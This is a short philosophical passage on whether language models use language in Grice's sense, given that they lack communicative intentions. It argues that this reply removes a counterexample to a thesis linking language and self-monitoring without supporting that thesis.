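A follower of Grice can also argue that language models don't use language, because they don't intend to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that intention. If so, the models show that a system can produce sentences without explicit self-monitoring, but not that it can mean anything by them. This reply removes a counterexample to the language thesis but doesn't support the thesis, since communicative intentions may not require self-monitoring.
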